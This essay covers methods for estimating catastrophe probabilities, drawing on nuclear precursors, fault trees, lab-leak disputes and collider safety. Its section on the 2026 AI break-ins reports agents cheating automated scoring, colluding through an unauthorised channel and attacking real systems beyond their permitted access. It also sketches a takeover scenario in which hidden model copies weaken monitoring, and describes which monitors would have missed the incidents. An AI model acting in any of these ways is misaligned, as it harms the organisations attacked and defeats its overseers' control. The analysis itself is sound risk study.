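The estimate also depends on choices made within a class. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate in the second row depends on a prior. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which after n inventions without an extinction gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next. Seven threatening inventions would give about 6%, and 81 would give 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into a few broad categories therefore gives a much higher estimate than listing them singly, even though the evidence is the same.

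Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all inferences of this kind. They think the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and that we can learn nothing about either from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. This objection is strongest against the comparison with animals. The fate of mammoths may tell us something about what happens to a weaker species when a stronger one competes with it, but mammoths did not build humans and could not test them beforehand.

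However, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that no forecast has a single correct reference class. Car insurers, for example, must decide which drivers resemble a new customer. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015 but still belonged to several classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. If having to choose a class disqualified an estimate, it would disqualify car insurers' estimates too. Freitas-Groff makes a related reply to the complaint that each side will pick the class that suits it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

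This reply justifies using reference classes, but the resulting numbers are still imprecise. In Narayanan and Kapoor's illustration, an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary by a factor of about 1,700. In a world of 8 billion people, a research programme that cut this risk by a tenth would avert 80,000 expected deaths at the bottom of the range and about 133 million at the top. Reference classes can show that the risk is not obviously negligible, as Freitas-Groff argues, but a funder cannot use them to judge whether the programme is better than a vaccine.

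### Counting near misses in nuclear power

A near miss is more closely connected to a catastrophe than a small attack or an old invention is, because it is the start of the same chain of events. Nuclear engineers call near misses precursors and have used them to estimate the frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the method behind the accident precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

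1. The regulator collects reports of initiating events, such as a loss of outside electricity, and of weaknesses, such as a backup system that would not have worked.
2. An analyst enters each event into a model of the plant. Whatever failed in reality counts as failed, and everything else keeps its ordinary chance of failing.
3. The model gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have melted given what had already gone wrong.
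4. The analyst adds these probabilities together and divides by the number of reactor-years, one reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year.

core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has 50 minor precursors with a conditional probability of 0.001 each and two serious ones with 0.05 each. These probabilities add up to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the estimated frequency of core melts is 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, although none has happened. The two serious events contribute twice as much to the estimate as the 50 minor ones.

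Wheatley and colleagues estimated 0.6 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for US reactors from 1980 onwards, with an 80% interval from 0.4 to 0.8, based on 327 precursors in 3,440 reactor-years. No US power reactor suffered core damage in that period, so the rule of three would only have given an upper limit of about 9 per 10,000. Counting precursors replaces that upper limit with an estimate known to within a factor of two, provided that the conditional probabilities are right.

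The method can also show whether prevention worked. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the regulator then ordered many changes. Wheatley and colleagues found that the estimated frequency of core damage fell by two orders of magnitude afterwards, and they credit the refits and the lessons learned. The regulator had estimated the frequency for 1969–79 at 23 per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 3,440 reactor-years since 1980 would have produced about eight core damage accidents, whereas the later rate implies 0.2. The difference, nearly eight accidents, is an estimate of averted harm that could not have been calculated from the period's record of zero accidents alone. Because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, it includes the effects of every other improvement made in those years.

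The conditional probabilities are the weak point because nobody observes them. The 80% interval covers only chance variation in the number and seriousness of the precursors, not mistakes in the plant models. The regulator gave the Three Mile Island accident a probability of 1, but Wheatley and colleagues think this gives it too much weight, since a valve that stuck open there might have closed. For events outside the United States, they had to infer the probabilities from official severity scores, which made the probabilities very imprecise.

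Estimates based on precursors can also miss a hazard that gives few warnings. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the estimate is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the events at Fukushima in 2011 and 13.5 with them. A large tsunami causes few partial failures in ordinary years, so decades of routine reports contained little sign of it. But real events can reveal sequences that modellers overlooked. The regulator's models lacked 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

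### Asking how past events could have gone worse

The 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant about 10 kilometres from the one that melted down. One of its four outside power lines survived, its operators managed the emergency well, and its cores stayed intact. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) use this near miss to criticise the official severity scale, which runs from 0 to 7 and gives near misses at most a 3. Each level is about ten times as serious as the one below, so by the scale's own logic an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level-7 disaster should score 6, even if the disaster is avoided.

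Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge an event by how it ended and neglect how it might have ended. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) proposes countering it by deliberately searching for downward counterfactuals, which are ways a past event could have turned out worse. Analysts begin with a real event and ask what small change would have increased the loss by, say, 10%. They then look for a change that would have made it worse again, and continue until nobody can suggest another plausible step. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person adding a step in turn, because people vary in how well they imagine disasters.

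Woo's best-known example is the EgyptAir flight from New York that a pilot deliberately crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999. The loss would have been greater if the plane had hit boats near the coast, greater still if it had crashed in Queens, and greatest if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. In 1994, hijackers had already intended to bring an Air France plane down over the Eiffel Tower. Woo concludes that analysts could have conceived of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance, and adds that Osama bin Laden reportedly got the idea from the EgyptAir crash.

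The example is persuasive partly because the reader knows what happened later. Other analysts starting from the same crash could have imagined a bomb in the hold, a strike on a nuclear plant or a wave of copycat pilots, and Woo does not count the imagined disasters that never happened. The method identifies ways a catastrophe could happen but does not show how probable they are.

Scientists can estimate an event's probability when they can simulate it many times. After record rain flooded southern England in the winter of 2013–14, climate modellers simulated many versions of recent decades' weather and found a 7% chance in any winter that at least one month would break the existing rainfall record in the south-east. No comparable simulator exists for terrorism. Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, argue that imagining a worse version of the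 coronavirus disease MERS in 2015 would have prepared the world better for COVID-19. That seems plausible, and governments could have acted on the scenario without knowing its probability.

### What a near miss reveals

People often disagree about whether a near miss is good or bad news. The event shows that a dangerous sequence can start, which suggests fragility, but also that something stopped it, which suggests that safeguards work. Both inferences are legitimate, because the frequency of catastrophe is a product:

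catastrophes per year = dangerous sequences per year × chance that the last safeguard fails

A near miss is evidence that the first factor, the frequency of dangerous sequences, is higher and that the second, the chance that the safeguard fails, is lower. It should make someone who had thought such sequences almost impossible more worried, but slightly reassure someone who had expected one every year and doubted the safeguard.

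A single near miss is weak evidence of how reliable the safeguard is. A safeguard that fails half the time has a 50% chance of stopping the next dangerous sequence, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance, so a single success is only about twice as likely with the better safeguard. Ten successes in a row are more than 900 times as likely with it. A long series of near misses without an accident can therefore be reassuring about the safeguard, even though it also shows that dangerous sequences are common.

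This calculation assumes that the same safeguard stopped the sequence of events each time. Investigators need to find out whether a barrier worked as designed or the sequence ended by luck. At Fukushima Daini, both played a part. The operators' skill might help again, but a plant can't rely on one power line out of four surviving.

Near misses can provide feedback on prevention that a one-shot catastrophe can't, but only if three conditions hold. They must lie on the causal path to the catastrophe, so that fewer near misses would mean a lower risk. They must happen often enough to count, and the number of opportunities for them to happen must be known. Finally, people with rival theories must agree beforehand on what each observation would show, because otherwise each side can explain it afterwards in its own terms.

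The condition of prior agreement comes from *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*. One sign the paper suggests for AI is a system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. For pandemics, the sign might be sustained transmission between people. The paper stresses that both camps must agree not only on a necessary step towards disaster, but also on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates.

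The gain from such an agreement can be large. Suppose the pessimists' theory implies a 30% chance each year that the chosen sign will appear, and the optimists' theory implies a 2% chance. One appearance would favour the pessimists' theory by a factor of 15, while three years without one would favour the optimists' theory by a factor of (0.98/0.70)³, or about 2.7.

### The AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible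 tasks by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models worked alone in every incident, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task.

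People dispute whether these break-ins lie on the path to a catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues that they do. She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. In her scenario, agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group and weaken the monitoring. They gain control of the company as its staff hand over more and more work, at a time when governments and armies may depend on its systems.

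Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, attributes the incident more to how engineers built and separated the machines than to what the models were trying to do. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, likewise blames human failures and inadequate safeguards at OpenAI, and thinks that describing the agents as a civilisation distracts from them. These explanations are partly compatible with Cotra's, since the kind of takeover she describes would also need weak safeguards. The explanations differ on whether better isolation would remove the danger or only postpone it.

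Nuclear regulators have models that give the probability of the remaining steps, but nobody has one for AI. "More than 50% of the way" is a judgement of distance, and an event can be halfway to a catastrophe and still be very unlikely to become one. For a single step, though, AI developers can rerun the incident, which reactor engineers cannot do. One of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

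Reruns of the most serious case, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, were no more comforting. Clearer signs that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These are measured conditional probabilities, whereas a reactor analyst has to get such probabilities from a plant model. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

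The safeguards can be tested in the same way. The models had been running without the protections that Anthropic puts on its public products, and Anthropic checked afterwards what those protections and other monitors would have done. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and one set of filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event was more fragile. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

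Both the incidents and the opportunities for them are hard to count. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts with internet access, found a fourth incident among them, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which produced no further case of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those runs gave the model neither an instruction to attack something nor an open connection. The useful denominator would be the number of runs with both, which corresponds to reactor-years in the nuclear method. In the OpenAI case, the 700 agents influenced one another, so they are closer to one event than to 700.

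The rival camps also had not agreed on what a break-in would mean. In July, Anthropic thought its first three incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it still did not regard this as a new kind of misalignment. Cotra lists five things she had wrongly expected before the investigation, including the number of agents and their motive. The list makes her change of mind easier to follow, but she published it after the facts were known, and nobody on the other side had made a matching prediction.

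The next round of tests can be more informative because the two explanations predict different results. If poor isolation is the whole explanation, models in a properly sealed environment should mostly avoid forbidden shortcuts. If the models' own tendencies are to blame, the models should keep trying to escape or to deceive the scorer, and developers can run enough trials to count the attempts. The 30% rate in the newer models suggests that their tendencies are to blame, but a sceptic can answer that these models knew the exercise was harmless. Before the next test, both sides would have to decide whether a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated should count as an excuse.

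## Calculating the risk from its component failures

The plant models that regulators use to weigh near misses can also estimate the risk of a meltdown directly. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. A model of how the parts depend on one another converts these rates into the probability of a meltdown. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, seems well suited to unprecedented events because it requires base rates only for the parts. It can be tested on nuclear power because enough reactors have melted down to compare the calculated risk with the actual one.

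### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram for calculating the probability of a system failure from the probabilities of its component failures. The analyst starts with the event to avoid and works backwards through its possible causes, connecting them with AND gates and OR gates. At an AND gate, the output fails only if every input fails, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, the output fails if any input fails, and the analyst can add the probabilities as long as they are small.

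Take an invented reactor that melts if it loses cooling, which can happen in two ways:

- The plant loses outside electricity (once in 10 years) AND both backup generators fail to start (1 in 100 each): 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year.
- A cooling pipe breaks (once in 1,000 years) AND the emergency water supply fails (1 in 1,000): 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 a year.

An OR gate joins the two routes, which gives 0.000011 meltdowns a year, or one in about 91,000 years. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that General Electric used the same reasoning in 1966 to put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities.

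Multiplying is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate causes, about 11 times the earlier figure. Suppose also that a flood comes once in 1,000 years and knocks out the outside power and both generators together.

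| What the tree includes | Meltdowns per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.000011 | 91,000 years |
| Shared generator faults as well | 0.00011 | 9,200 years |
| The flood as well | 0.0011 | 900 years |

Each generator still fails to start one time in a hundred in ordinary conditions, but the risk has risen a hundredfold. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators, and in 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 of them. To show what independence implies, Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

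Timing can create the same problem. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), Wortman, Kee and Kannan point out that the usual calculation multiplies the rate of dangerous disturbances by the fraction of time that the plant's protections are unavailable. The result is right only if disturbances are no more common when the protections are down. Suppose the protections are down 1% of the time and disturbances normally happen once in ten years, but ten times as often during that 1%, perhaps because repair work causes both. The usual calculation gives about one accident in 900 years, while the true rate is one in 100 years. Wortman and colleagues conclude that the assumption makes estimates too optimistic, and that plant records rarely contain enough data to correct it.

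Analysts of nuclear reactors have known about shared causes for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission included them in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive assessment of this kind. Analysts have more trouble with causes that nobody has thought of. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the same regulator, gives two examples of dangers that analysts modelled late. They developed detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and they modelled reactors during shutdown after a French study of about 1990 found that the risk could be comparable to the risk at full power. Both dangers already existed, but earlier calculations had largely left them out.

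For events that depend on human decisions, analysts often use a chain of conditional probabilities instead of a tree:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A has happened) × P(C if A and B have happened)

Each probability in the chain must take account of the events before it. Officers may rarely mistake a false alarm for an attack in an ordinary week, but they are more likely to do so during a crisis, so a chain that starts with a crisis needs the probability for a crisis. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events leading from a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis to war. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly selected evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". The later events in his chain have never occurred, so estimating their probabilities requires more judgment than estimating a pump's failure rate from thousands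 of pumps.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study calculated a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four melts in the 14,766 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by the end of 2011. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548, which excludes the Reactor Safety Study's rate. If that rate had been right for every reactor, the expected number of melts would have been 0.74, and the probability of four or more about 0.7%.

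Calculated and observed frequencies compare as follows, with all figures in core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years:

| Basis | Frequency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, Reactor Safety Study | 0.5 | – |
| Calculated, US plants in recent assessments | 0.5 | 0.04–1 across plants |
| Calculated, new designs | – | 0.0004–0.02 |
| Observed, United States (1 accident) | 3 | 0.1–8 |
| Observed, world (Rose and Sweeting, 4 accidents) | 2.7 | 0.7–6.9 |
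| Observed, world (Raju, 8 accidents) | 5.2 | – |

Raju tested the much lower figures that manufacturers have published for new reactors. Areva calculated 7.08 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its European reactor, Westinghouse calculated 5.09 for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 1 for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. At Areva's rate, the world's 15,247 reactor-years up to 2012 should have produced about 0.01 accidents, but Raju counted eight. With a uniform prior, Raju calculated a probability of about 10^−18 or less that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure, even when counting the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident.

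The manufacturers were describing new designs, but the accidents happened in old ones, so that result refutes only a claim about reactors in general, which nobody had made. Raju anticipated this and let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, which raised the probability for Areva's figure only to about 10^−11. However, the calculation allowed safety to improve at most fiftyfold over the whole history of the industry. Reaching Areva's rate from the observed one would take a more than 700-fold improvement, so the assumption nearly excluded Areva's claim before any data were considered. The accident record gives good reason to distrust such low numbers, but it doesn't show how safe the new designs are.

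Siu and colleagues make a similar objection to all the worldwide statistics. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that the reactors are exchangeable, meaning that an accident at one is equally informative about every other. But calculated risks differ more than twentyfold even among US plants, because of differences in equipment, procedures and exposure to floods or earthquakes. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design that no US power company used. The record for US light-water reactors alone is one accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the rate the Reactor Safety Study calculated, the probability of at least one accident in that time was about 17%, so the US record does not contradict the study.

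It does not confirm the study either. The regulator's 90% interval for the US frequency runs from 0.1 to 8 per 10,000 reactor-years, which includes both the calculated 0.5 and a rate ten times as high. The precursor estimate of 0.6 for US reactors since 1980 agrees well with the calculations, but it relies on the same kind of plant models and could have the same omissions.

The regulator's second reply is that reactors have become safer. Siu and colleagues report that the calculated chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% a year in the mid-1990s to about 0.5%, partly because of changes to the models as well as to the plants. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in a list of 99 accidents and incidents worldwide, most of them much less serious than a meltdown. The yearly probability of such an event per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4%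 in 2010. A shorter list of 16 more serious events showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Both lists depend on what became public. The United States had 54 recorded accidents, while the rate elsewhere would have implied about 15, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether US reactors had more accidents or better records. Incidents may also have become less dangerous without becoming much rarer, which would fit the larger improvement that precursor analysis found after Three Mile Island.

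Analysts also disagree about the number of accidents. Siu and colleagues list published estimates for the world's power reactors that are based on between three and 11 accidents. The longest list includes experimental reactors. Some analysts count Fukushima once because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, while Raju counts each reactor because each contributes its own years to the denominator. Raju also includes partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and Greifswald in East Germany, which Rose and Sweeting leave out, and omits one in Scotland that they include. The resulting frequencies still range only from about 2 to 8 per 10,000 reactor-years. The definition of an accident can therefore explain a fourfold difference, but not the gap between the historical record and the figures for new designs.

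Siu and colleagues also say that risk assessments do not predict anything. They compare an assessment to a model of two dice, which gives 7 as the most likely total without implying that the next throw will be a 7. An accident that follows a path to which the model assigned a low probability does not by itself prove the model wrong. This is fair for a single accident, but repeated accidents can test a calculated frequency, just as several double sixes in a row should make a gambler start to doubt the dice.

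*WASH-1400* (1981), an early defence of the Reactor Safety Study named after the study's report number, accepted that test. It compared the study's calculation with the experience of commercial reactors and the US Navy and concluded that the study's median could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Rose and Sweeting's later worldwide estimate is 5.4 times as high as the study's figure, though it also covers other reactor types.

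Raju also draws evidence from the manufacturers' behaviour. India's liability law let the operator of a plant recover some compensation from the supplier of faulty equipment, and foreign suppliers refused to sell on those terms. At the accident rate for Kudankulam, insuring the full capped liability should cost only about 2,500 rupees per reactor each year. Raju infers that the suppliers did not believe their own estimates. Raju acknowledges that they may also have feared that a later government would lift the cap. A company might also refuse to accept even a tiny chance of ruin.

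The evidence therefore suggests that the older worldwide predictions were moderately too low, shows no clear error in those for US plants, and gives strong reason to suspect the lowest figures. Operating experience can settle such questions in time because hundreds of reactors run at once. By the rule of thumb for quiet periods, it takes about 6,700 accident-free reactor-years to distinguish a rate of 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years from a rate of 5. The world's roughly 440 reactors accumulate that in 15 years, if they are similar enough to count together. Distinguishing the same yearly risks for a single global hazard would take about 6,700 years.

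### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Some virologists study how bird flu could become a human pandemic by developing strains that spread through the air between ferrets. Critics fear that such a strain could infect a laboratory worker and escape. Both sides of the dispute have estimated this risk with a chain of two links:

escapes per year = laboratory infections per year × chance that an infection spreads further

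*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, reports that the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01–0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier calculated that a laboratory worker would become infected and infect others less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier works at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, whose laboratory does these experiments.

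They began with the same US records, which contain four infections in high-containment laboratories during 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5–60% chance of further spread. Fouchier made eight changes, and together they divide the result by about 40 million:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Counts the laboratory's 10 workers, not an average US laboratory | 3.4 |
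| Uses "less than one" infection, because none of the four involved a virus | 4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, protective clothing and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of the workers | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Infected workers release less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 people to one or none | 100 |
| The strain spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

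Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier writes that nobody knows exactly how effective the individual safety measures are, and he assumes "at least a factor of 10" for those in the third row. The figures for vaccination and drugs have better support from trials, but those trials measured protection against ordinary infections, not infections from laboratory accidents.

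Most of the measures are real, and Fouchier is right that an average US laboratory is a poor reference class for one with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. But multiplying the factors treats the measures as if they failed independently. Drugs and quarantine both begin only when someone notices an exposure, so neither would apply after an unnoticed one. If 10% of infections came from unnoticed exposures, the total risk would be about 50 times as high, with every other factor unchanged. Without the drugs, the infected worker might also release more virus, which would weaken the first factor of 100 too.

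The starting rate is no more reliable. In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby object that the US records count everyone with access to dangerous microbes, even people who spend little time in the laboratory. One US institute that recorded hours had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about 1% per 2,000 hours. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, that is more than 150 times the rate per person in the records both sides had used.

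Lipsitch and Inglesby also apply the rule of three to the absence of viral infections. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, barely below the original 4 in 2,044. They add that high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan have had accidental infections, and that laboratories often fail to report such infections.

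A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, estimated a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because this figure covers the whole country, it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is still far higher than one pandemic in billions of years. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of the firm's staff, then called for basic research on laboratory accidents. Measuring how often unnoticed exposures occur would do more to narrow this dispute than another calculation from the same four infections.

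### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

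The safety report supplies only the first term on the right, P(X if A). Suppose it gives a risk of one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The overall risk is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A more precise figure for the calculated risk would barely change the overall risk.

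A 1 in 1,000 chance of error in a risk calculation is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A calculation can contain errors in its arithmetic, its model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity because nobody had discovered it yet.

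The correction matters mainly for very small risks. If the calculated risk is 5 in 100,000, as for current US reactors, and there is a 1% chance that the true figure is ten times higher, the estimate rises by only 9%. If the calculated risk is 1 in 10 million, as for the Kudankulam reactors, and there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the estimate rises elevenfold. The effect is larger still for Fouchier's influenza figure, where even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are right would raise the yearly risk from at most 3 in 100 billion to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

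Ord and colleagues developed the formula for particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists used the survival of stars under bombardment by cosmic rays to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the observation selection effect, a problem the original reviewers had missed. Their correction still gave a very low risk.

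Ord and colleagues used the formula in reverse to calculate how strong the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of catastrophe must stay below 1,000/6,500,000,000, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for being that confident and called for more analysis before the collider started.

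Their argument is weakest here, because a flaw in a proof of safety does not create a way to destroy the Earth. If the proof fails, the risk is whatever it was without the proof, which could be far below 0.15% for a speculative particle that nobody has observed. In their example, if the risk after an error is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only 2 in a billion. The formula shows that a calculated risk of 10^−9 should not be taken at face value, but the corrected number depends on a probability that is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They also apply their argument to itself and find that even if their correction had a 90% chance of being mistaken, the other 10% would still raise the estimate from 10^−9 to about 10^−7.

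Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error. The main safety paper on black holes at CERN first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, according to several physical theories. If that was wrong, a stable black hole should still be unable to shed its electric charge in the way a disaster would require. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers still observe these stars. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million, provided that no shared assumption could make them fail together.

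Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised how physicists had presented the Brookhaven results. One group's bound of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, multiplied by 6 billion people, allows for up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious bound allowed for 60,000. The first group had also written that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but over those 50 million decades its bound permits a high probability of destroying the Earth. The second group had at first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism it removed such statements and relied instead on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

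Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The expected number of deaths could be lower than 120, and the true risk may be zero. A bound can justify an experiment only if it is low enough for the stakes, and neither group had said beforehand how low that was. By analogy with radiation limits, Kent argued that the risk should be at most about 10^−15 a year, even if future generations are given no value. The formula for flawed arguments makes this standard almost impossible to meet by calculation. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error would meet it only if the risk, given an error, were below one in a trillion. Kent's more practical proposal is to agree on the acceptable risk well in advance, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

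### Using the results without trusting the total

Regulators often defend fault trees as a way to find weak points and compare repairs, even if the estimate of total risk is unreliable. The Reactor Safety Study supports this defence. It found that small leaks, human error and shared causes could matter more than the rupture of a large cooling pipe, on which many engineers had concentrated. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it did not regard the study's numbers for overall risk as reliable, but the accident at Three Mile Island a year later was of a kind the study had pointed to. The reactor lost coolant through a valve that had stuck open, and its operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water.

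Siu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to trust comparisons of risk more than estimates of total risk. The regulator judges a proposed change by the difference between the calculated risk before and after it. Both figures come from the same model, so many of its errors cancel. US guidance treats an increase below one in a million per reactor-year as small.

Whether the errors cancel depends on what they are. Suppose, for example, that the owner of the invented reactor adds a third generator beside the other two. The table compares the third generator's effect in the tree with only independent failures and in the tree that also includes the shared faults and the flood.

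| | Independent failures only | Shared faults and flood included |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before, per million years | 11 | 1,109 |
| Risk after, per million years | 1.1 | 1,101 |
| Meltdowns averted, per million years | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Proportional reduction | 90% | 0.7% |

The simple tree's total is off by a factor of 100, and its proportional reduction is off by even more. But its estimate of the number of meltdowns averted is nearly right, because the missing causes add almost the same amount to the total with and without the generator. An evaluator of averted burden could therefore use the difference between the tree's two totals. It would be a serious mistake to multiply the tree's 90% reduction by a more realistic total from another source, because that would credit the generator with averting about 1,000 meltdowns per million years when it averts eight.

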